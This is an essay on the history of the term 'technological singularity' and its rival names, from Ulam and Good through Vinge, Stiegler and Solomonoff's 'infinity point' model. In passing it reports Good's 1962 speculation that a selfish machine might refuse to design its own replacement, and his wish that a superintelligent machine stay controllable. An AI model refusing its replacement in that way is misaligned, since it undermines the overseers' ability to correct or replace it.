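# The Technological Singularity: how the term arose and which names competed with it

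## The idea and its first two names, 1958 and 1965

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history when machines, or people enhanced by technology, become more intelligent than anyone now alive, and after which technical change goes beyond what anyone now alive could understand. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s, and for much of that time they have disagreed about what to call it. Most of the public now knows it as "the Singularity", the name that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used in the 1980s. Others called much the same thing "the infinity point" or "the Spike". Two older names are "essential singularity", which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam put into print in 1958, and "intelligence explosion", which the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965.

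People make technology, and throughout recorded history their tools have improved while their brains have stayed about the same. If the tools became good enough to improve those brains, or to replace them with something more intelligent, the intelligence that produces technology would improve too, and the pace of progress would no longer depend on how fast humans can think.

Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, distinguished nine meanings of the term in the literature. They range from accelerating change to progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, though he thought few people, if any, found the last plausible. He credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with observing in 1998 that most of the variety comes down to three claims. *Verticality* is the claim that technology will at some point develop extremely fast, so that a graph of progress looks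 almost vertical. *Superintelligence* is the claim that minds far beyond the human will come into being. *Unpredictability* is the claim that people today can foresee nothing beyond a certain date, except perhaps what follows directly from the laws of physics.

Bostrom complained that Vinge seemed to believe all three without saying which one defined the word. This left it unclear whether the Singularity would have happened if progress turned nearly vertical and superhuman minds appeared, but people had foreseen much of what followed. Bostrom admitted that the question was purely verbal, but he wanted an answer so that people would stop talking past one another. He had particular doubts about Unpredictability, because anyone who believed that nothing about the aftermath could be known would have no reason to try to make it go well.

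The three claims need not all be true together. Very cheap automated manufacturing might speed everything up without any mind cleverer than a human one. A superhuman machine might arrive in a world where experiments still take years and factories still need permits. A large war could make the next century unforeseeable without either. So it is fair to ask which of the three claims are part of a name's meaning and which its users merely assume.

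### Growth that reaches infinity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or grows without limit, such as x = 0 for the function 1/x. The word is relevant to technology because some laws of growth contain such a point, though the most familiar one does not.

That familiar law is exponential growth, in which a quantity increases in proportion to its own size:

dx/dt = kx, which gives x = x₀e^(kt)

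Here x₀ is the starting size and k is the growth rate. The percentage rate is constant, so the doubling time is too, and the quantity is finite at every date. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Ed Felten, a computer scientist who describes himself as a Singularity skeptic, uses a bank account as an example. At 1% a year, the balance always doubles about every 70 years, and no year is special. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows much faster but follows the same kind of curve.

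Hyperbolic growth differs in one exponent. The percentage rate itself now rises with size:

dx/dt = kx², which gives x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t)

Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives the solution, whose denominator shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(kx₀), when x becomes infinite. With k = 0.02 and x₀ = 1, both curves start out growing at 2% a year.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
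| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 37.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 43.75 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite |

The exponential doubles about every 35 years, while the hyperbola doubles in 25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25. Each of the hyperbola's doublings takes half as long as the one before, and since 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 and so on adds up to 50, infinitely many doublings fit in before year 50. After that, the formula gives nonsensical values, such as minus 50 for year 51.

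Sandberg notes that the general law dx/dt = gx^φ produces an infinity at a finite date for any φ above 1, not just φ = 2, while φ = 1 gives the ordinary exponential. With the same 2% start and φ = 1.1, the infinity is delayed until year 500. Faster-than-exponential growth does not always produce such an infinity, however. The function e^(t²) outgrows every exponential but is still finite at every date.

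Felten wrote that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially over time. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied under the post that this was wrong about history, because the human population once grew at 0.001% a year, later at 0.01%, then at 0.1% and then at 1%. Christiano is right about the past. A model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg sets out, offers a simple mechanism. More people means more inventors, and inventors build on existing technology, so technology grows in proportion both to population and to itself. The model also assumes that output per head stays at subsistence, so every improvement leads to more people instead of richer ones. Together, these assumptions make population grow at a rate proportional to its square, which is the hyperbolic law above.

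Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) had already extended such a curve to its end in *Doomsday*. Crowding lowers fertility in an ordinary animal population, but they proposed that creatures able to communicate might become more productive as their numbers rose. They fitted a hyperbola to estimates of the human population over the centuries, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The date is also Heinz von Foerster's birthday, which suggests that the choice of day was not serious. The press still took it seriously. Science News ran the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* in November 1960, and as the date drew near, Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* still presented it as a deadline for humanity.

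Of all the dates people have attached to a singularity, this is the only one at which a formula actually reaches infinity. The date has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. On a hyperbola of this kind, the population is roughly a constant divided by the number of years remaining, so it doubles whenever the remaining time halves. Starting from three billion people in 1960, with 66 years to go, the curve gives six billion in 1993, twelve billion in 2010 and twenty-four billion in 2018. The true figures were roughly five and a half billion, seven billion and a little under eight billion.

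The fit held up tolerably for a generation and then failed badly. Population growth peaked at around 2% a year in the 1960s and, Sandberg reports, left the hyperbolic path in the 1970s. He summarises the account of the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, who thinks that people moved from having many children to having few and investing more in each. The subsistence assumption in Kremer's model therefore no longer held. Once families turned rising output into income and schooling instead of births, a larger and more inventive population no longer led to faster population growth.

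Such formulas can be read more charitably. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who study crashes and other critical points, hold that singularities are idealisations that never occur in nature but, in a passage Sandberg quotes, "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". The demographic turn of the 1970s fits that description, but it came half a century before the formula's date, and so generous a reading could justify almost any hyperbolic formula whose prediction failed.

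### Two parts of a black hole

In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained the name by analogy with mathematics and physics. In mathematics, he said, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know.

The physical analogy is easy to misread because a black hole has two remarkable features, the singularity and the event horizon. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, implies that a sufficiently massive body collapsing under its own weight ends in a singularity, a region of infinite density. Most physicists take that infinity as a sign that the theory has stopped applying, and doubt that anything in nature is really infinite. The event horizon, further out, is the surface from inside which nothing,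 including light, can escape. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, it would be about three kilometres from the centre. Nothing is infinite at the horizon, and a traveller falling into a large enough black hole would cross it without noticing anything in particular, but would be destroyed later. People outside can never learn what happens within.

Writers on technology often confuse a black hole's singularity, the point at its center, with its event horizon. LessWrong's *Event horizon thesis* describes the view that people cannot see beyond the technological singularity, just as they cannot see beyond a black hole's event horizon. The comparison is with the horizon, even though the name comes from the singularity. Felten likewise calls the Singularity a "cultural event horizon" and then asks whether machine intelligence could grow at an infinite rate, which is a question about the singularity.

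Bostrom's claims help to clarify the black hole metaphor. The infinite quantity corresponds to Verticality taken to its extreme, and the horizon, which blocks the view, corresponds to Unpredictability. A blog post, *The event horizon is near*, proposes renaming the whole idea after the horizon, and adds that the horizon always seems to be further down to someone falling in. This fits forecasting fairly well, because the date beyond which people could foresee nothing useful was different for people in 1900 than for people in 1950, and it will presumably move again. Neither part of the metaphor relates to Superintelligence, so someone who knew only the metaphor could not guess that the subject was minds.

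### What Ulam reported

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and design the first electronic computers, died on 8 February 1957. *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958) is a long tribute to him in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. Ulam had been his friend for 25 years and included a few pages of reminiscence before surveying his mathematics. In them he recalls a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, he writes, human life could not go on in its familiar form.

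Ulam's sentence about the singularity is in his own words and doesn't establish that von Neumann used the term. It begins "One conversation centered on" and has no quotation marks, although it directly follows a passage in quotation marks in which von Neumann worries that humanity may one day lose interest in science. Ulam gives neither the date of the conversation nor the name of the person who supplied the word. Von Neumann evidently took part and may well have said "singularity". Later writers often go further and say that he coined the term, or at least used it. Vinge, in the reference list to his 2005 talk, describes von Neumann as "using the term 'singularity'" about technical progress.

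An archive file at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton shows that the sentence about the singularity existed a few months before it was published. The file holds Ulam's typescript and his exchange about it with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the Institute's director (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958). Ulam sent the draft on 30 December 1957, apologising that he had written it in haste, and Oppenheimer answered on 9 January that he would not change a word. The sentence in the typescript is identical to the printed version, so no editor added it.

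"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. Such functions can have three kinds of singularity at an isolated point. The mildest is a gap that a single value fills. For example, sin(z)/z has no value at z = 0, but giving it the value 1 there removes the gap. The next is a pole, where the function goes to infinity from every direction, as 1/z does at zero. The hyperbola in the table above has a pole at year 50. The most severe is an essential singularity, and the standard example is e^(1/z) at z = 0. As z approaches zero, this function goes to infinity along the positive numbers and to zero along the negative numbers. Along the imaginary axis, it keeps moving around a circle and never settles on a value. In any neighbourhood of the point, however small, it takes every complex value except zero infinitely many times.

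Taken in its technical sense, Ulam's phrase would describe a history that approaches no limit as the date nears and comes close to every possible outcome. That is odder than runaway growth, and much closer to Unpredictability than to Verticality.

Ulam probably meant "essential singularity" as a figure of speech, though he could hardly have missed its technical meaning. He was a mathematician writing about another mathematician for an audience of mathematicians. On the next page he says that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation", the method by which mathematicians extend a function beyond the region where they first defined it. The draft has "analytic prolongation", which Ulam changed to the more usual English term, and this suggests he took some care over such metaphors. But accelerating progress would lead to a pole, not an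 essential singularity, if it led to a singularity at all, and "essential" is also an ordinary English word for "fundamental". Ulam's own explanation, that human affairs could not continue as we know them, describes a break without specifying a kind of singularity. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recalls an earlier use of the metaphor by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote in the 1870s of "singular points" in human affairs at which prediction becomes impossible.

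As for the cause of the break, Ulam mentions technology and the mode of human life but not thinking machines, although von Neumann had spent his last years on the theory of automata and Ulam discusses that work elsewhere in the tribute. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the 1993 essay that made his own use of the word famous, Vinge quotes Ulam's sentence and remarks that von Neumann still seems to have been thinking of normal progress, not of the superhuman intellect that Vinge considered the essence of the Singularity. In his 2005 talk, Vinge again separates the two ideas, listing Ulam's notion of incomprehensibly rapid progress among the things to compare with the Singularity.

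Von Neumann's own writing supports Vinge's account. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, he argued that the accelerating industrial revolution had reached a limit of safety. Since the eighteenth century, technology had had room to expand, both geographically and politically, but that room was running out. The crisis he described results from using powerful tools on a finite planet and does not require superhuman intelligence. By Bostrom's test, the 1958 phrase asserts Verticality, comes close to Unpredictability and leaves out Superintelligence.

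### Good's explosion

Good supplied the missing claim. He was a British statistician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War, and he made the argument several times. It was already in "Speculations on Perceptrons and other Automata", a report he wrote for IBM in 1959. He referred back to that report in a four-page note of 1962, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out the argument in steps. The hard part, he thought, would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Someone who had managed that could probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, because a lizard's chief handicap is the size of its brain. Going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton "and better" would cost only a small percentage more. In the decisive step, the builders educate the machine, teach it how it is constructed,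 and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

Good wrote that at that stage there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science". Medicine would advance greatly from one month to the next, and human researchers might only be able to watch. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

The version that people quote comes from Good's 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", which replaces the lizard and the baby with a definition. In the passage that Felten reproduces, an ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than people can, including machines better than itself, and those machines could do the same. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that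 leaves human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention human beings need ever make. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

This argument is tidier than the ladder but easier to challenge. The definition guarantees that the machine beats every human designer, but not that it can improve on itself by a useful margin, since the next design might be harder than the last by more than the designer has improved. Good had seen difficulties of this sort in 1962. In a footnote he wondered whether a brain above a certain number of neurons would become impossible to organise, as businesses and countries can grow too large. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the explosion would have to wait for specially bred human geniuses, but he thought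 it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. He also considered a selfish machine that would refuse to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it enlarge itself instead. An editor of the volume added in square brackets that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway.

"Intelligence explosion", a phrase that AI researchers took up again decades later, names a process in which machines design better machines, which then design better ones. It specifies no date or formula. In terms of the growth law given earlier, Good never says what φ is. If each generation improves by the same percentage in the same time, growth is exponential and the level is always finite. If the generations also come faster and faster, an infinity at a finite date is possible. If the gains shrink, growth can level off. Suppose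 the first machine scores 100 on some scale, the second gains 100 points, the third 50, the fourth 25, and so on. Every machine is better than the one that designed it, and the early ones far surpass people, but none ever reaches 300. This is still an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, because a note to his 1962 paper defines "explosive" only by comparison with the past, as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

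Good also thought that people could say something sensible about a world with superhuman minds, and his 1962 paper makes many forecasts about it, some of them jokes. The end of disease would cause overpopulation, and cheap robots would cause unemployment. The machines would offer political and economic advice, partly to make up for the trouble their existence had caused. Eventually there ought to be only one machine, under the control of the United Nations. If the Americans and the Russians built the first two, the machines would presumably decide to link themselves into one.

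The 1965 paper makes the same assumption, that people can still partly choose the outcome and can tell beforehand which outcome to want. The second half of its best-known sentence, which quotations often leave out, sets a condition that makes sense only under this assumption. Sandberg stops at "the last invention that man need ever make," while Felten includes the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

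## Vernor Vinge's "singularity", 1982 to 1989

Good assumed that people could say a fair amount about a world with superhuman minds. In the 1960s Vinge, a science fiction writer, tried to write a story about such a mind, and an editor told him that nobody could write one. He first named this difficulty in 1982, calling it the "singularity", a term that describes the difficulty better than it describes the machines.

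### The story nobody could write

Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, when he left to write full-time. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* dates his first published story, "Apartness", to June 1965. His second, "Bookworm, Run!", appeared in the American magazine *Analog* in March 1966. Its hero, Norman Simmons, is a chimpanzee. According to Wikipedia's *Bookworm, Run!*, surgery has given Norman human intelligence, and his brain is wirelessly linked to a computer.

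Before writing about the chimpanzee, Vinge drafted a story about a human being with computer-enhanced intelligence. His younger sister talked him into writing about an animal instead, according to the blog essay *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012). After the chimpanzee story was published, he returned to the human one, which John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected with a note: "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Campbell died in 1971, so he rejected it at least eleven years before Vinge began to call the problem a "singularity".

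Both stories depend on the same invention. Vinge could describe what Norman, the chimpanzee, thinks and wants because the invention raises him to human intelligence, but it would raise a human to a level of intelligence that nobody has reached.

Authors often invent characters cleverer than themselves by imitating faster thought. A detective-story writer can spend a month arranging clues that the detective sees through in a minute, and the reader can still follow the detective's explanation at the end. Campbell's objection therefore holds only if superhuman thought would differ in some way besides speed, so that people could not follow it even with unlimited time and a patient explanation. Vinge eventually came to rely on this stronger idea. In his first novel, *Grimm's World* (1969), and the novella "True Names" (1981), people with enhanced minds conquer their worlds or threaten to, an ambition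 any reader can understand. The blog essay dates the change to 1983, when he accepted that such people might want things ordinary humans could not make sense of.

### The panel in 1982

Vinge told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in a 2003 interview that he first used "singularity" in this sense on a panel at the 1982 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-82). According to AAAI's record, the conference ran from 18 to 20 August at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh. In a 2012 interview with *Lightspeed*, Vinge recalled being there with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and the science-fiction writers Robert Sheckley and Jim Hogan.

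Vinge's memory is the only source for the panellists' names. AAAI's record lists the organisers and the programme committee but no panels, and Vinge was speaking thirty years after the event and began with "I think". He told much the same story in 2001, 2003, 2008 and 2012, with small slips. In the 2003 interview, for example, he dates the panel to 1982 but then speaks of his ideas "since 1981". The meeting is therefore well established, and the panellists are likely to be the people he named.

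Vinge recalled telling the audience that human-level artificial intelligence would shake the world, and that what came after a superhuman one would be "fundamentally unintelligible". He thought the comparison with a black hole had occurred to him while he was talking. He said his one special contribution was the term, since the idea of superhuman machines went back at least to the 1950s and the idea that people might not understand them "was probably lurking out there too". Ulam had printed the word 24 years earlier, but Vinge seems to have arrived at it without knowing that. He said he looked into precursors for a NASA talk in the early 1990s, and he told Blaschke that he had "discovered" Good's paper.

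To explain what he meant by "unintelligible", Vinge liked to compare Mark Twain with a goldfish. If a time machine brought Twain to the twenty-first century, someone could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish.

Twain could not have predicted the modern world, but he could understand it if someone explained it to him. Vinge's Singularity requires a world that would baffle Twain even after an explanation. Bostrom's Unpredictability concerns foresight, which is an easier standard to meet. By that standard the Singularity may already have happened. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* reports that some people argue this, because past cultures could not have predicted a life lived through the internet and mobile phones.

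Superhuman minds might not leave people in the goldfish's position. Unlike goldfish, people have language and can ask questions. They already rely on explanations from doctors and physicists that they only partly follow, and they can check some results without understanding how anyone reached them. The gap might be more like the one between an expert and a child. Vinge's analogy describes an enormous gap but doesn't establish that the real one would be so large.

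### The first person to object to the name

Hans Moravec, a roboticist whom Vinge met at the same conference, had a different complaint. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) includes a 2008 interview in which Vinge described the exchange. Vinge recalled that Moravec already knew the argument and agreed with all of it, except that he would not have called it a singularity. Moravec said the transition would be smooth and perfectly intelligible to anyone taking part, and that he intended to "ride that curve" himself.

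Moravec was thinking of people who become more intelligent as the technology does. They would never face a world far beyond their understanding, because their understanding would grow along with the world. The traveller who crosses a black hole's horizon without noticing is in the same position. A singularity in mathematics or physics is different, because a function that is undefined at a point is undefined for everybody.

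Vinge largely accepted the objection. He told Orban that his claims about unintelligibility might be "a moot point" if people became smarter on the way, and he told Lightspeed that the world after the Singularity would be unintelligible "to the likes of you and me" but not to people who had enhanced their own minds. He kept the word, but after that concession it describes how the future looks to people who have not enhanced their minds, who are the only readers a present-day novelist has.

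### The *Omni* piece

Vinge put the word into print within five months. His piece appeared in "First Word", an opinion column in the popular science and science fiction magazine *Omni*, on page 10 of the January 1983 issue. He later remembered it as about 900 words long.

The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* reproduces the central passage, in which Vinge predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own. "When this happens, human history will have reached a kind of singularity," he writes. He describes the change as being as hard to see into as the "knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", and says the world will then pass far beyond human understanding. He believes a number of science-fiction writers are already troubled by the singularity, because it makes "realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible". Anyone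 who wants to set a story more than a century ahead, he says, needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

Vinge included the nuclear war as a convenience for plotting, which suggests that he was worried about how to write stories set in the future. If superhuman minds are a few decades away and starships are a few centuries away, a present-day author cannot portray whoever will fly the starships. A war would interrupt this sequence by wrecking the laboratories. Vinge told Blaschke that a very large disaster sends people back to a lower technical level and leaves a mixture of technologies that an author can still describe. He soon took this approach himself in *The Peace War* (1984), a novel that the blog essay calls a post-holocaust adventure.

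Vinge seems to have minded the loss. He told Blaschke that he liked stories on the grand scale of Olaf Stapledon, whose novels cover millions of years and whole galaxies. But even interplanetary empires now seemed likely to come after the human era, and he said, "That's sad, since the present-day audience and I are not post-human." In his 1993 essay, which also circulates as *Technological Singularity*, he wrote that science-fiction writers had felt "an opaque wall across the future".

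The *Omni* comparison already mixes a black hole's singularity with its horizon. It refers to the centre, but Vinge's explanation in 2012 was about the horizon. He said that in general relativity only a few types of information get out of a black hole. Physicists outside can measure its mass, electric charge and spin, but can learn nothing else about what fell in.

Still, the centre of a black hole suits Vinge's complaint better than the horizon does. The Long Now Foundation, which credits Vinge with applying the metaphor to human events, quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who wrote that at the singularity "our ability to predict the future would break down". The laws of physics still hold behind the horizon, so a physicist can calculate what a falling traveller would meet there, even though no report will ever come back. At the singularity itself, physicists can no longer use those laws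 to calculate what happens. Writers of "hard" science fiction, the kind that tries to respect known science, also work out consequences from what is known, adding what seems likely. They have never needed reports from the future, so a horizon would not stop them, but Vinge said they could no longer work out the consequences.

The passage contains two of Bostrom's three claims, superintelligence and unpredictability. People create minds greater than their own, and as a result the future becomes unpredictable, in the strong sense that Vinge gave the idea. The word "singularity" refers to this unpredictability. The passage does not claim verticality. Vinge says that the new minds will arrive "soon", but that describes when they will arrive, not how fast technology will improve, and nothing in the passage depends on the speed of progress before or after. Even if the superhuman minds took two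 hundred years to produce their first invention, a novelist would still be unable to say what they were thinking.

This helps with Bostrom's complaint that Vinge never said which claim defined the word. Vinge in effect gave two answers. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, *Singular Visionary*, he said he called it a singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". He told Orban that the Singularity "comes down to making or becoming things that are smarter than humans". The answers are compatible if the first explains the name and the second defines the event. But the name then assumes that what follows the event is unknowable. If superhuman minds appeared and people found them fairly easy to understand, Vinge's event would have happened, but the name would not suit it.

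### Humanity goes missing

*Marooned in Realtime*, the 1986 sequel to *The Peace War*, deals with the problem by having its characters skip the Singularity and arrive afterwards, rather than by having a war hold technology back.

They do this with a "bobble", a field inside which no time passes and which nothing outside can damage. People have entered bobbles for various reasons and set them to last for different periods. Those who come out after about 2250 find the Earth's cities empty and in ruins, and most of the story takes place some fifty million years after that, among the few people left. The book is a mystery novel whose detective has a crime to solve, but the much larger puzzle is where everyone went.

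The survivors disagree about what to call it. Many call it the Extinction, which assumes that humanity died. One of them blames an alien attack, and another, a religious man, believes he has missed the Second Coming. Two space travellers, Della Lu and Tunç Blumenthal, favour the term Singularity. They suggest that humans became ultra-intelligent and left for another kind of existence, better suited to interests that the survivors cannot understand. Vinge seems to prefer this explanation, as *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* observes, but he never confirms it.

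In the novel, then, the singularity is one of several competing theories about the disappearance. It is an odd theory for a mystery, because if it is right, people like the survivors could not understand what happened. Vinge was in much the same position as an author, since he could no more fill in the gap in history ahead of him than Lu and Blumenthal could fill it in afterward.

Little can be concluded from their failure, however. With no witnesses and after fifty million years of erosion, they could not have reconstructed even an ordinary plague.

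The novel also adds speed, which the *Omni* passage had left out. Early in the twenty-third century, one group of people with slightly enhanced minds learns to distil antimatter directly from the Sun and to build a time machine. Just two years later, another group, enhanced a little further, finds such projects boring. The intervals between stages are now very short, which adds Verticality to the other two claims. Vinge had a good dramatic reason for the speed. A survivor's knowledge of the period depends on when he entered his bobble, and two years' difference matters a great deal only if the world changed in those two years. But from then on, a reader could reasonably take the pace of change to be part of the word's meaning.

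SF Encyclopedia lists the bobbles among several devices that let authors avoid portraying minds they cannot imagine. "Bookworm, Run!" is another of its examples, because the story shows what enhancement does to an animal and leaves the human case to the reader. In Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953), humanity changes into something incomprehensible on the last pages, which leaves no more story to tell. Vinge set his book after the change, so he could write an adventure with characters of ordinary intelligence. This did not answer Campbell's objection, since nobody in the book describes a superhuman mind from the inside.

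### "The Gentle Seduction"

In April 1989 *Analog* published "The Gentle Seduction" by Marc Stiegler. One character asks another whether she has ever heard of Singularity, without "the", and explains that it is a time in the future when technology will change so fast that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". The speaker attributes the idea to "Vernor and Vinge", as if they were two people. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction marks the error with "[sic]".

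This definition consists almost entirely of Verticality and includes no superhuman minds. It does include a limit on what people can cope with, but that limit is one of time and stamina, unlike Vinge's, where extra time would not help the goldfish. Mark Twain, set down in the middle of Stiegler's Singularity, would need far longer than a day or two to catch up, and by then there would be more to learn. He would be exhausted and out of date, but he would understand what he had learned so far.

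Stiegler's character comes close to Ulam's phrase of 1958, in which accelerating technology was the only cause. Vinge told the magazine *Locus* in a 2001 interview that the fundamental reason was that "technology creates something that is smarter than human". Stiegler, writing six years after Vinge's piece in *Omni*, credited Vinge by name, or nearly, but left out that reason.

The definition is only a line of dialogue, and the speaker may well be simplifying a strange idea. The rest of the story is more complicated. The woman he is talking to distrusts technology, but over a very long life she accepts one improvement after another, none of them alarming at the time, until she is far beyond human. She follows Moravec's curve without intending to. But a definition is easier to repeat than a plot, and accelerating change is easier to explain to a stranger than the limits of human comprehension,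 partly because the stranger has probably felt something like accelerating change and need not believe in thinking machines.

### What the dictionaries have

The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, which collects dated quotations for the genre's vocabulary, defines the singularity first as the point at which technological innovation "radically transforms society", and then, after "esp.", as the point at which artificial general intelligence outpaces human intelligence. Vinge's meaning has thus become a special case of a broader one that is closer to Stiegler's.

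The earliest quotation is the *Omni* passage of 1983, and the next is Stiegler's of 1989. The list omits *Marooned in Realtime*, which came out between them, so the six-year gap does not mean that nobody used the word. In the *Omni* passage, Vinge writes "a kind of singularity" and then "this singularity", both in lowercase, as a comparison. Stiegler capitalizes the word and does not explain the metaphor, so the comparison had become a name at some point in the 1980s.

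The editors still want an "antedating", a printed use from before 1983. They rely partly on readers to send in quotations. A contributor called Treesong sent the one from *Omni*, and Malcolm Farmer sent the one from Stiegler. The "earliest" use is therefore the earliest that anyone has noticed and reported. Vinge's remarks on the panel don't count because he spoke them, but if someone at the conference wrote them up that autumn, that report would move the earliest recorded use back to 1982.

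The dictionary's entry begins in 1983, and the editors do not explain why. Ulam's earlier tribute to von Neumann seems an obvious candidate for the first quotation. His sentence fits the first half of the definition fairly well, and Vinge mentions it in the *Locus* interview, which the dictionary quotes at length. The editors may have thought "some essential singularity" was a description and not yet a term, but one could say the same of "a kind of singularity".

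The 1983 date is secure. Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists the piece under January 1983 as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity", and Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, also gives the page number. Socrates (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, published a scan of the page, which Josh Calder had tracked down. Some histories put the piece ten years too late. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* dates Vinge's use of the word in *Omni* to January 1993, followed by his NASA essay that March. The mistake is easy to make because Vinge wrote about the singularity in both 1983 and 1993, but the later date conflicts with Stiegler, whose character explains Vinge's word almost four years before January 1993.

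## Ray Solomonoff's "infinity point", 1985

In June 1985, about two and a half years after Vinge's *Omni* piece, Ray Solomonoff published a model in which the number of computer scientists, human and artificial, becomes infinite at a definite date, which he called the "infinity point". Vinge had given no equation for his singularity.

Solomonoff (1926–2009) studied physics at the University of Chicago and was one of about ten people at the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, an obituary by Péter Gács and Paul Vitányi, he stayed all summer and wrote a memo on inductive inference, which includes the problem of predicting how a sequence will continue. He worked on that problem for the rest of his life. His best-known result is algorithmic probability (1960), which gives some weight to every computer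 program that could have produced some data, and the most weight to the shortest.

### The milestones

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described seven milestones, one already past and six still to come.

| Milestone | What it is | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth meeting | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985, more likely 2 to 25 |
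| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and absorb most of it | About the same time as C |
| E | Near-human problem solving in fields such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
| F | A machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
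| G | A machine with many times that capacity | See the model below |

Solomonoff thought B was the bottleneck because too few people were working on general theory. The commercial success of expert systems, programs that apply many stored facts in one narrow field, was drawing graduate students away. After E, he thought, progress would depend mostly on the price of hardware. Training the first intelligent machine would be very expensive, but the next would cost little to train because its builders could copy the first one's memory.

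### The two equations

Let c be the size of the computer science community, machines included, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on machines. If R = 1, a year's budget at starting prices buys as much capacity as the whole human community has. With t in years, Solomonoff's model is:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

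In the equation for c, a fixed annual budget buys artificial researchers, and it buys more of them each year as prices fall. Solomonoff also assumes that the number of humans stays constant, that machines never wear out, and that a machine with a human's capacity counts as a full researcher from the day it arrives.

In the equation for x, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of people and machines working on it. Solomonoff assumed that the price of computing was halving every four years, so he set A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733. Once machines have doubled the size of this community, the price halves every two years.

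To combine the equations, rewrite the second as dx/dt = Acx and divide the first by it. The x cancels, leaving dc/dx = R/(Ac), or Ac dc = R dx. Integrating from the starting values gives A(c² − 1)/2 = R(x − 1). Solving for Rx, which is dc/dt, gives the equation that Solomonoff printed:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² makes this a form of hyperbolic growth. Any positive R, however small, sends c to infinity in a finite time. c grows at the rate R at first and never more slowly, so it reaches 2 within 1/R years. From there the squared term alone would take it to infinity in (ln 3)/A years, about 6.3, and continued spending shortens that time. If R is zero, nobody buys any machines, c stays at 1, and computing power keeps doubling every four years.

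The exact time T also follows by integration. Write K for 2R/A − 1, so that dc/dt = (A/2)(c² + K). When K is positive, the time for c to go from 1 to infinity is:

T = 2/(A√K) × arctan √K

When K is negative, as it is for R = 0.01, the integral gives a logarithm instead. With b = √(−K):

T = 1/(Ab) × ln((1 + b)/(1 − b))

| R | Time printed in 1985 | Time by direct integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
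| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

The printed times are five to seven weeks too long. Solomonoff does not show his working, but he may have computed the curve in small steps, which tends to underestimate a curve that bends upwards. Sandberg repeats the printed figures in his survey. The difference does not affect the argument.

The budget has surprisingly little effect on when the infinity point arrives. When R is small, cutting the budget to a tenth delays it by only about 13 years, the time that the ordinary fall in prices takes to make computing ten times cheaper. R does not appear in the squared term, so once c is large, the time remaining is about 11.5/c years whatever the budget.

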